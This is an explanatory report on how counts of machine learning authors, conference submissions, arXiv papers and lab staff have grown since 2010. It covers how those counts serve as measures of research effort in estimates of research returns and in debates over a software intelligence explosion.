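# Growth in the number of machine learning researchers, authors and conference submissions

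## What is counted, and how the counts grew from 2010 to 2025

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task by fitting themselves to data. Its researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences rather than in journals, and many also post their papers online. Public records of both show fast growth since 2010. The largest conference, NeurIPS, received 1,219 submissions in 2010 and 21,575 in 2025. Forecasters have used counts like these as a stand-in for the amount of human work that goes into AI research, so it matters what each count includes.

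NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2018), dates from 1987. Its main rivals are ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, and ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which began in 2013. All three work in much the same way. Authors submit papers by a deadline, the organisers reject some without review (a "desk rejection"), and other researchers review the rest. Some authors withdraw their papers, as they did with about a quarter of those submitted to ICLR 2025. The programme committee then accepts between a fifth and a third of all submissions.

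Submission and acceptance counts measure papers rather than people. Attendance measures people, but it includes students, recruiters and engineers who wrote nothing for the meeting, and it misses authors who stayed at home. The closest measure of the number of researchers is the number of unique authors, meaning the different people who appear on a set of papers in some period, each counted once. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) examined 87,137 papers from eleven AI conferences and found one person with more than 80 accepted papers in 2023. That person adds one to a count of unique authors, as does a student with a single paper.

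The other main record is arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Authors file each paper under one or more categories. The two most relevant here are cs.LG (machine learning) and cs.AI (artificial intelligence in general).

### Growth rates

Growth in these series is easiest to compare in log points per year, the change in the natural logarithm of a count divided by the number of years:

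g = ln(N_end / N_start) / years

A count that doubles every year has an annual log growth rate g of ln 2, or about 0.69. For other rates, the doubling time in years is 0.69/g, and the ordinary percentage rate is e^g − 1. Because logarithms turn products into sums, log growth in papers equals log growth in authors plus log growth in papers per author.

Attendance at NeurIPS grew from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019 (NeurIPS, 2025). This 9.6-fold increase over nine years is equivalent to 0.25 log points a year, or 29%, with a doubling every 2.8 years. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. This 2.28-fold increase over five years is equivalent to about 0.165 log points a year, or 18%, with a doubling every 4.2 years.

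The difference between those two results is mostly not a slowdown, because they measure different things. According to Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,219 in 2010 to 6,743 in 2019, a rate of 0.19 a year, which is well below the rate for attendance. The later rate also depends heavily on the starting year. Submissions dipped to 9,122 in 2021, and from that low point they grew by 0.215 a year to 2025. Over the whole fifteen years, the rate was again 0.19 a year.

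### Submissions and attendance

The attendance figures below come from the conferences themselves: the NeurIPS fact sheet, ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). The NeurIPS submission figures for 2020, 2024 and 2025 and the ICLR submission figure for 2025 also come from the conferences. Most of the other submission figures come from Paper Copilot, including its *ICML statistics*. A dash means no figure is available.

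| Year | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS attendance | ICML submissions | ICML attendance | ICLR submissions | ICLR attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,219 | 1,354 | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 1,838 | 3,852 | 1,037 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 8,008 | 1,676 | 2,429 | 490 | – |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 13,000 | 3,424 | 6,483 | 1,579 | 2,600 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 22,823 (virtual) | 4,990 | 10,806 (virtual) | 2,594 | 5,600 (virtual) |
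| 2021 | 9,122 | 17,091 (virtual) | 5,513 | 8,863 (virtual) | 3,014 | 6,300 (virtual) |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 16,382 | 6,538 | 7,921 | 4,955 | 3,758 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 19,756 | 9,473 | 9,095 | 7,304 | 6,533 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | about 26,382 | 12,107 | over 8,000 | 11,603 | 11,137 |

Submissions to NeurIPS and ICML each grew by about 0.246 log points a year, or 28%, from 2015 to 2025. Submissions to ICLR grew much faster, by about 0.40 log points a year, or 49%, from 2017. But ICLR was a young conference, and some of its growth must have come from people who would otherwise have submitted elsewhere.

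Attendance is no longer a useful measure of growth from 2020 onward. The 2020 and 2021 meetings were virtual, so nobody had to travel, and NeurIPS registrations rose by three quarters in one year. They fell when the meeting returned to a physical venue in 2022. NeurIPS (2024) lists in-person attendance separately for the later years, and only 9,835 of the 15,390 registrants in 2022 came in person. In-person attendance passed its 2019 level in 2023, when it reached 13,307, but a lottery for places limited it in 2024. Location also affects attendance. ICLR had 5,200 virtual participants in 2022 and 3,758 participants in Kigali in 2023, although its submissions rose by 45%. The official totals are also imprecise. The parts that NeurIPS lists for 2025 add up to 27,329, about 900 more than its stated total.

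Submissions are steadier, but the totals differ by source. For ICLR 2025, the organisers give 11,603 and Paper Copilot gives 11,672. Paper Copilot includes withdrawn and desk-rejected papers, but it lists 148 desk rejections and the gap is only 69, so the treatment of desk rejections cannot fully explain it. A 0.6% difference hardly matters for measuring growth. For ICML 2024, Paper Copilot gives 9,653 and a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!* (2025), gives 9,473. The lower figure is more likely right because it fits the 27.5% acceptance rate that ICML (2024) published. It also fits an email from the organisers, quoted in the thread, that describes the 12,107 submissions in 2025 (excluding desk-rejected papers) as a rise of 28%. From 9,653, the rise would have been 25%.

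Mixing tracks causes larger errors. NeurIPS received 15,671 main-track submissions in 2024, or 17,491 including the datasets and benchmarks track. Comparing the combined 2024 total with the main-track total for 2023 gives growth of 42%, but the main track grew by 27%.

The conferences have deadlines at different times of year, so a paper rejected by one can be submitted to the next, where it counts again. The three totals for 2025 add up to 45,285 submissions, which is certainly more than the number of distinct papers. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of resubmission, but a simple model gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose that authors write N new papers a year, committees accept a share a of all submissions, and authors resubmit a share s of the rejected papers. Ignoring growth, total submissions settle at N / (1 − s(1 − a)). If a is 0.25, there are 1.6 submissions for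 every new paper when s is 0.5, and 2.5 when s is 0.8. Resubmission affects the growth rate only if this ratio changes. If s had risen from 0.5 to 0.8 over ten years, that alone would have added about 0.045 log points a year.

Acceptance counts add little to submission counts as a measure of growth, even though a conference accepts a paper only once, because committees have kept accepting a similar share. NeurIPS accepted 25% of its submissions in 2013 and 24.5% in 2025. Acceptance counts also depend on conference rules. Azad and Banu found that the numbers of papers and authors rose from 2014 to 2023 at nearly every conference they studied, except IJCAI, a general AI conference where they levelled off. They attributed the levelling off to IJCAI's limit of eight submissions per author.

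### Papers on arXiv

Growth on arXiv was faster still for a time. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly compilation of AI statistics, found that papers in cs.LG increased tenfold between 2015 and 2020, or 0.46 log points a year, and that the category made up 32.0% of AI papers on the server in 2020. MoClaw (2026), a software vendor that queried arXiv directly, counted 46,004 papers in cs.LG in 2025, 4.4 times as many as in 2018, and 45,131 in cs.AI, 13.2 times as many. The vendor's figures deserve some caution because it gives two totals for its categories in 2025, 114,888 and 147,565, and the category counts add up only to the first.

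On those numbers, cs.AI grew by 0.37 log points a year and cs.LG by 0.21. Much of the difference may come from cross-listing, which counts one paper in every category it is filed under. MoClaw attributes part of the rise in cs.AI to authors who added the label to papers that belong in a more specific category. The cs.AI count can therefore rise without any additional papers. Adding the cs.AI and cs.LG counts together also counts the papers they share twice.

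Counting each paper once across a group of categories solves this problem. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight AI-related categories, including cs.LG, cs.AI, computer vision and robotics. Its results imply that the number of papers grew by about 0.29 log points a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025.

That removes the double counting, but some of the growth on arXiv still comes from posting there becoming more common, rather than from an increase in research. From 2010 to 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while the number in DBLP, a bibliography of formally published work, only doubled. Over the same years, the share of DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points.

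### Unique authors

There appears to be no published yearly series of unique author counts for cs.LG or cs.AI alone. Existing counts cover different sets of papers and differ by a factor of ten or more.

An early figure that people still repeat comes from the *State of AI Report* for 2019, an annual review by two investors, which put the number of authors at about 20,000. VentureBeat (2019) reported that a survey by the Canadian company Element AI found 22,400 people with at least one paper at a leading AI conference in 2018, up 19% from 2017 and 36% from 2015. That puts 2017 at about 18,800, so 20,000 is a fair round number for either year. Element AI (2019) states that this survey covered 21 conferences and its previous one covered three. Adding 18 conferences would have raised the count by more than 19%, so the company presumably recounted the earlier years using the larger set, but its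 published account of the method does not make this clear. At face value, the count grew by 0.10 log points a year from 2015 to 2018, the slowest growth of any series here for those years.

*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports nearly 54,000 authors for 2019, up from 194 in 2000. The early counts cannot cover the whole field, since the one for 2000 rests on 91 papers and NeurIPS alone accepted 152 that year. The growth therefore reflects the dataset's coverage as much as the number of researchers. At NeurIPS alone, Azad and Banu counted over 13,000 authors with accepted papers in 2023.

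Li and colleagues have the best long series of author counts. Their tables add up to 155,620 people with at least one computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 and 308,583 in 2025, an increase of 0.17 log points a year. In the eight AI categories, the implied growth in authors from 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 is about 0.295 log points a year, or 34%, a doubling about every 2.3 years. At ICLR, the number of people submitting papers grew by a factor of 25.0 between 2017 and 2025, while the number of submissions grew by a factor of 23.9.

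New researchers probably account for a good deal less of this growth than the rates suggest. About three quarters of the people who first appeared in arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The number of computer science authors in DBLP grew by only about 0.07 log points a year from 2010–2012 to 2021–2023, a third of the arXiv rate over the same period. DBLP covers all of computer science, and machine learning surely grew faster than the rest, so 0.07 is too low for machine learning, while 0.295 is too high by an unknown amount.

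Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2022 to 2025, after the release of ChatGPT. Paper counts are therefore a reasonable guide to growth in the number of authors over that period. Li and colleagues split each paper equally among its authors, so that total papers equal the number of authors times the average share per author, and then measured how much each factor contributed to the growth.

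Although the average has been stable, it now takes less to count as an author, because longer author lists bring in people with small parts in the work. The mean computer science paper on arXiv had 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. Among authors in their first year on arXiv, 57% had less than a quarter of a paper to their credit in 2025, up from 47% in 2021. More than half of the people who posted computer science papers in 2021 posted none in 2025. Because of this turnover, the number of authors counted depends heavily on the length of the period. The eight AI categories had 569,869 different authors from 2010 to 2025, but in any given year, most of them were not active.

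The last difficulty is matching names to people. A person who publishes as both "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" is counted twice, and two people called Wei Zhang may be counted as one. The first error looks small, since name cleaning and matching by Li and colleagues lowered their 2025 count by 1.4%. The second is harder to remove, because it takes outside evidence to tell which papers belong to whom. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) linked machine learning authors on arXiv to their profiles in Scopus, a commercial database of publications. It found profiles for 90.1% of them, and 96% of 300 randomly chosen matches were correct, which leaves about one author in seven without a reliable link. Shared names also become more common as a field grows, so a count of raw names will tend to understate growth slightly.

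## Author counts as a measure of research labour, 2020 to early 2025

Economists used head counts to study research before forecasters applied them to AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates a field's research productivity by dividing its rate of progress by the number of researchers working in it.

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing yearly research spending by a researcher's typical wage, rather than by counting people, according to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in What's New Under the Sun, Matt Clancy's newsletter on the economics of innovation. The result is the number of "effective researchers" that the whole budget could hire, so it includes spending on equipment. A count of authors leaves out equipment, which in machine learning is mostly computing.

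The best-known result in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The number has grown at a steady rate of about 35% a year, but maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to about one eighteenth of its old level. Critics object that chip research now has many goals besides density. Clancy answers that density's share of the work would have had to fall from 100% to about 5% to explain the increase in researchers, which seems too large a drop.

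It is less certain that the pattern is general. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the returns to their research rose sharply. It points to faster obsolescence and stronger rivalry between firms. This is a reason not to assume that ideas get harder to find everywhere, though it does not overturn the count for chips, because the paper covers manufacturing as a whole.

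### The research production equation

For AI, forecasters use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI performance a given amount of computing yields, and I is research effort:

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much growth increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers produces only 41% more growth, because some of them duplicate or hinder each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant rate forever.

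The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, combines the two effects. It is much easier to estimate than either exponent when growth is steady. If A grows at a constant rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. Effort pushes the logarithm of the right side up by λ times the growth rate of I, and harder ideas pull it down by β times the growth rate of A. These must cancel:

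λ · g_I = β · g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If software efficiency grows by 0.9 log points a year, doubling about every nine months, and research effort grows by 0.3 log points a year, then r = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so efficiency doubles three times each time cumulative effort doubles.

Forecasters care whether r is above 1 because of what would happen if AI systems took over the research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the short derivation. With a fixed stock of computing c, research effort becomes I = cA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into the equation gives:

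growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without additional hardware. This is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down. However, r alone does not determine how quickly the growth rate changes. For example, r is 3 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2 and when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, but each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.32 in the first case and only 1.15 in the second.

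The derivation assumes that computing power for experiments is not a bottleneck. According to DeepMind's document, this makes the model too optimistic, although holding the stock of chips fixed would make it too pessimistic, because companies will probably keep adding chips. The estimate of r is also too high if larger experiments caused part of the past progress, because dividing all of that progress by growth in authors attributes too much of it to them.

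An author count can be far too large or too small and still give the right r, as long as it is off by the same factor every year, because a constant factor leaves g_I unchanged. This helps, since published counts differ greatly in size. Errors in the growth rate, however, do change r. With efficiency growing at 0.9, the growth in authors across the eight AI categories on arXiv (0.295) gives an r of about 3, and the growth in computer science authors in DBLP (0.07) gives about 13. Anything that inflates author growth, such as a growing share of researchers posting on arXiv, lowers r and makes acceleration look less likely than it should.

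### Research productivity in machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu applied the approach of Bloom and colleagues to machine learning in a 2020 dissertation. The dissertation covered 93 benchmarks (standard tests, such as accuracy at classifying a fixed set of images), 56 of them in computer vision. To measure effort, Besiroglu counted the unique authors who had published on each subfield, using papers from arXiv and Web of Science, a commercial index of research papers.

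What's New Under the Sun reports that effort in computer vision rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress, so the improvement per researcher fell. The same was true of language processing and machine learning on graphs (data about networks). A fall is believable, but its size is doubtful because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so progress on any one test must eventually slow, however productive the field is. Some of the additional authors were existing researchers who had only begun to post on arXiv, which would also exaggerate the fall.

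Productivity can also fall when r is well above 1. In the worked case, efficiency grows at a steady 0.9 a year while effort grows at 0.3, so progress per researcher falls by 26% a year even though r is 3. Besiroglu's finding suggests that β is above 0, but an explosion depends on whether β is smaller than λ.

### Estimates of r for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r directly for five kinds of software. All three worked at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. For four of the five, they measured research effort by counting unique authors in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that tags papers by subject. The exception was Stockfish, a free chess program whose contributors check proposed changes on a shared testing platform, Fishtest.

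| Field | Measure of effort | Growth of software efficiency | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | g_A / g_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | Fishtest tests per day | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Unique authors | doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Unique authors | doubling every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
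| SAT solvers | Unique authors | doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Unique authors | doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The estimates based on authors are medians with 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error, and its efficiency here means how little experience a system needs. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints.

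Stockfish had by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and a daily measure of effort. They converted playing strength into efficiency using the known gain in strength from faster hardware. Efficiency and effort also did not rise in lockstep, so they could estimate λ (0.39) and β (0.48) separately. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that effort had no influence on progress (p = 0.004).

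Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole US economy did not pass even this easy test. Erdil and colleagues ran it and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). Productivity and researcher numbers had risen together so smoothly that the 67 yearly values were about as informative as three for separating λ from β. Author counts in machine learning also rise smoothly, so a longer series would not necessarily help much.

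Taken at face value, the Stockfish estimate of 0.83 means that progress would slow by about 6% with each doubling of efficiency if the program's own gains supplied the effort. But the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below 1, the threshold for acceleration, so the data do not exclude acceleration. People may also run more tests when a line of work looks promising, so that progress increases effort as well as resulting from it. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

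The steady-growth shortcut also fails badly for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted estimate. A project whose effort never grows still makes progress for some time, so dividing by its growth in effort would give an infinite r. A milder form of the same error can occur in a field that has not settled into steady growth. If machine learning is such a field, the r of 3 in the worked case could be much too high. Economists have yet to resolve this for AI, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns outside steady growth as future work.

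The four estimates based on author counts use much less data. Each field had only one overall rate of efficiency growth, which cannot determine the equation's three parameters. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from broad assumptions about λ and β, which put r between 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability, and updated them using that one rate. They also chose the starting assumptions so that steady growth was the typical outcome, which helps explain why the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are close to the simple ratio.

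DeepMind says the medians for these four fields are above 1, but not significantly. This overlooks SAT solvers, whose entire interval is above 1. The SAT solver result deserves little weight, though, because nobody measured the two-year doubling time directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a paper that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and then used the two-year doubling from Moore's law.

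The choice of authors to count may matter more than the statistics. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people with papers tagged as both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Deep learning was small in 2012, when their series starts, so this group grew very fast. The ratio of 1.45 implies that it grew by about 0.64 log points a year, more than twice the rate for the eight AI categories on arXiv over a similar period. At that slower rate, the ratio would have been about 3.1.

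Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty with corn and soybeans. Research effort rose more than 20-fold when they counted only plant breeding and engineering, and sixfold when they also counted work on pesticides and fertilisers. A narrow count misses useful ideas from neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes people whose work doesn't affect the measure of progress. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they had too little data to choose in a principled way.

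### From authors to a research budget in GATE

Forecasts also use the absolute number of authors. In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI could automate work and affect the world economy. Its figure for yearly spending on software research at the start of 2025 is based on the *State of AI Report*'s estimate of about 20,000 machine learning authors in 2019.

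Epoch AI assumes that there are now 50,000 researchers, up from 20,000 roughly five years earlier, but gives no source for the increase. That is growth of about 0.18 log points a year, close to the growth in computer science authors on arXiv after 2021, so the assumed growth rate is reasonable. At $100,000 each, the researchers' pay comes to $5 billion a year. Epoch AI leaves computing for experiments out of this budget because it considers researchers' effort the main source of better algorithms.

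The heading above this calculation gives the budget as $10 billion, but the model does not appear to use that number. The parameter table's default is $5 billion, with a range from $1 billion to $25 billion, and the calculation of θ also uses $5 billion. The $10 billion is probably a leftover or a slip. The same table gives the default for λ as 0.0625, but the text and the calculation of θ use 0.14.

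Even large errors in the number of researchers have only a modest effect on this part of the model. Epoch AI sets θ so that software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year, whatever the initial spending is. With λ at 0.14, doubling the starting budget to $10 billion would lower θ by about 9%, so a given sum spent later would produce about 9% less growth. Keeping the original count of 20,000 authors, which gives a budget of $2 billion, would raise θ by about 14%.

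The exponents matter more, and they come from Erdil and colleagues. Epoch AI gets the 0.14 by taking a λ of about 0.4 from Stockfish and multiplying it by 0.35, because research labour rises less than proportionally with spending. It gets a β of 0.32 by dividing 0.4 by an r of 1.25, a rough figure for software across several fields. *GATE* describes the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but the effort series behind it is a count of tests of a chess program.

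## Authors or laboratory staff: the dispute over effective effort, 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend more heavily on these estimates of r than *GATE* does. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate if AI systems took over all AI research. They compared how fast software efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research input had grown. This gave them an r between 1 and 4, so they judged an explosion plausible.

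The effort data behind the range are largely the author counts described above. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledge that their model and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, comes from computer vision. The several papers that now report an r somewhat above 1 partly reuse the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

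### From publications to payrolls

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort in two ways and distrusted both. Using publication data from OpenAlex, they estimated r at 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21), 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and about 1.2 for reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71).

It is not entirely clear whether they counted papers or authors. Their essay describes the measure as the number of papers, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the number of unique authors, the measure used in earlier Epoch AI work. The difference is probably small, since the number of papers per author has barely changed in recent years.

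The estimates of λ are a bigger worry. They average 1.40 over the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is still sound. Even if the ratio is sound, the speed of an explosion depends on the exponents themselves. Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages (λ of 1.40, β of 1.01) that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. With the same r but the λ of 0.39 from Stockfish, their method gives about four and a half years.

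For a measure that does not depend on publications, Ho and Whitfill turned to a single company. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, or 134% a year, and its spending on computing grew by 1.3 log points. (The same essay describes AI companies as "almost doubling" their staff each year, which would be slightly less than 0.69.) They combined the two growth rates, with a weight of 0.67 on computing:

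growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

The weight is computing's share of research spending, because a firm in a competitive market should spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, a computing share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. The midpoint of the two shares is 0.67. Ho and Whitfill put efficiency growth at 1.1, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. Using staff growth alone would have given an r of 1.29.

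*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff growth alone. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing yields on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If capability lags, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If efficiency lags, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks without supplying more labour.

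The efficiency return is the counterpart of r. Tadepalli takes efficiency growth to be 0.92 a year, a weighted average of four published rates. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in the computing that open models need to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions. For growth in research labour, Tadepalli uses 0.86, the average of 0.85 for OpenAI and 0.88 for AI laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) took the 0.88 figure from Epoch AI data. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is much higher, at 3.45. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

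Tadepalli concludes that the rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of it, while growth in research input accounts for 11%. That ranking depends on the ranges used in the simulations. The range for growth in research input was 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year, which excludes the growth rate of every author count covering machine learning as a whole.

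### How much the choice matters

The table below holds efficiency growth at Tadepalli's 0.92 and changes only the measure of effort. It is only illustrative, because the growth rates cover different periods and nobody has shown that any of them tracks useful research.

| Measure of effort | Growth in log points a year | 0.92 divided by growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff and computing combined | 1.15 | 0.8 |
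| OpenAI staff | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| Authors in eight AI categories on arXiv | 0.295 | 3.1 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2020 to 2025 | 0.165 | 5.6 |

Tadepalli's appendix puts staff growth across the sector at 23% a year, which is much closer to the growth in author counts than to OpenAI's growth. So the disagreement is more about whether to count the whole field or only the few leading companies than about whether to count papers or employees.

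Mismatched dates also affect the result, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff figures start in late 2022, and the rate for running open models covers April 2024 to November 2025, but the other three efficiency rates go back to 2012. The shortcut r = g_A / g_I also assumes steady growth. When hiring suddenly speeds up, as in this boom, the ratio stays below the true r until efficiency growth catches up. The shortcut would therefore underestimate r here, although it overestimated r for Stockfish.

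### Errors in author counts

Since only errors in a count's growth rate affect r, what matters for each weakness is whether it has been getting worse.

Unpublished laboratory work is probably the largest problem. Leading companies employ many researchers who publish little, and these companies' staff has grown about three times as fast as the number of authors, so using author counts makes r too high. The size of the error depends on how much of the useful work these companies do. If they do a tenth of it and their share grows at 0.85, while other authors' work grows at 0.295, total effort grows at 0.35 and the illustrative r falls from 3.1 to 2.6. If the companies do half, r falls to 1.6.

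Counting authors who work on unrelated topics, such as applying a standard model to hospital records, makes the estimate of r too low if their share has risen. A narrower count leaves them out, but one limited to language researchers also misses the computer vision work that inspired residual connections, a component of the transformer design that most language models use. Chan and colleagues note that the choice of boundary is harmless only if effort inside and outside it grows at the same rate.

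Part-time and student authors make r too low if their share has grown, because each counts as a whole person even for a few weeks of work. Their share does seem to have grown, since more newcomers are credited with less than a quarter of a paper. Longer author lists also lower r. On arXiv, the average list in computer science has lengthened by about 0.045 log points a year. Even if all the additional authors did almost nothing, subtracting this from 0.295 would raise the illustrative r only from 3.1 to 3.7.

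The effect of unequal skill is harder to estimate. Fast expansion probably lowers average skill, at least for a time, which makes the count grow faster than effective effort and r too low. If the most skilled researchers have meanwhile become more productive, that makes r too high. Tadepalli's more basic objection is that skill may not add up at all. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

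Duplicated work needs no correction, at least in principle, because λ already allows for it. Removing duplicated work from the count before calculating r would allow for it twice and overestimate r. But the historical r could still mislead if the amount of duplication changes. Rival companies that keep their methods secret have to rediscover each other's results, so the historical r may be too low for a single company whose AI researchers share everything.

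### Errors in staff counts

Payroll data capture the unpublished work, but most of their weaknesses bias r downward. Total staff includes people in sales, support and legal work. These groups may well have grown faster than research at OpenAI, because it became a large consumer business during the period the 0.85 covers. If researchers had fallen from 60% to 40% of staff over three years, for example, their number would have grown by about 0.71 a year, and Tadepalli's efficiency rate would give an r of 1.3.

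Movement between employers has a similar effect. A researcher who leaves a university or a rival company for OpenAI adds one to OpenAI's count but doesn't change the field's total. The move may still increase useful effort, since the researcher gains access to far more computing, but using one company's growth rate means counting every such hire as new labour. OpenAI has also grown faster than most companies, which makes it an unusual one to generalise from.

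OpenAI's researchers read academic papers and competitors' publications, so part of the company's efficiency gain comes from people who don't work there. Ho and Whitfill argue that labour and computing have probably grown more slowly in academia than in AI companies, so including academia would slow the growth of measured effort and raise r. They also give the counterargument that outside methods may be much less useful because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models.

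On labour alone, an r of about 1.1 looks more like a low estimate than a central one. The author counts suggest a higher value, but hardly 5.6, since that figure excludes the companies where much of the recent progress took place.

### Computing as a confounder

Chan and colleagues object that every estimate of r comes from years when researchers' computing grew rapidly along with their numbers. The estimates may therefore attribute to researchers progress that came from the added computing. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

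Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains with a lot of training computing and rather small ones with little. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 results Tadepalli uses, retrained older models with and without particular innovations. Their results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent improvements contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 is growth of only 0.09 log points a year. At that rate, r would be about 0.1 with laboratory staff as the measure of effort and 0.3 with authors in the eight arXiv categories.

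That correction goes too far, because companies would keep their present chips in an explosion and could still look for methods suited to those chips. A milder correction is to measure efficiency at a fixed level of performance. For image classification, OpenAI's estimate of the doubling time on this measure is 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's nine. Using OpenAI's figure would lower the ratio for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.8.

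Measuring research effort by computing as well as staff could change the conclusion about acceleration. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which research effort is the product of computing raised to the power 0.67 and labour raised to the power 0.33. If AI systems replace the researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed, only the labour part grows. Acceleration then requires 0.33 × r to exceed 1, so r would have to be above 3. All of their central estimates are below that threshold. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63 after this adjustment, although the top of its interval is 1.07, still above 1.

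When computing is included, it hardly matters whom one counts. With computing growing at 1.3 a year and efficiency at 0.92, the remaining return to labour is 0.27 using OpenAI's staff and 0.33 using NeurIPS submissions. Without computing, the figures were 1.1 and 5.6. Computing has surely grown more slowly across the field than at OpenAI, but even if it grew by only 0.5 a year, the figure for submissions would still be 0.79.

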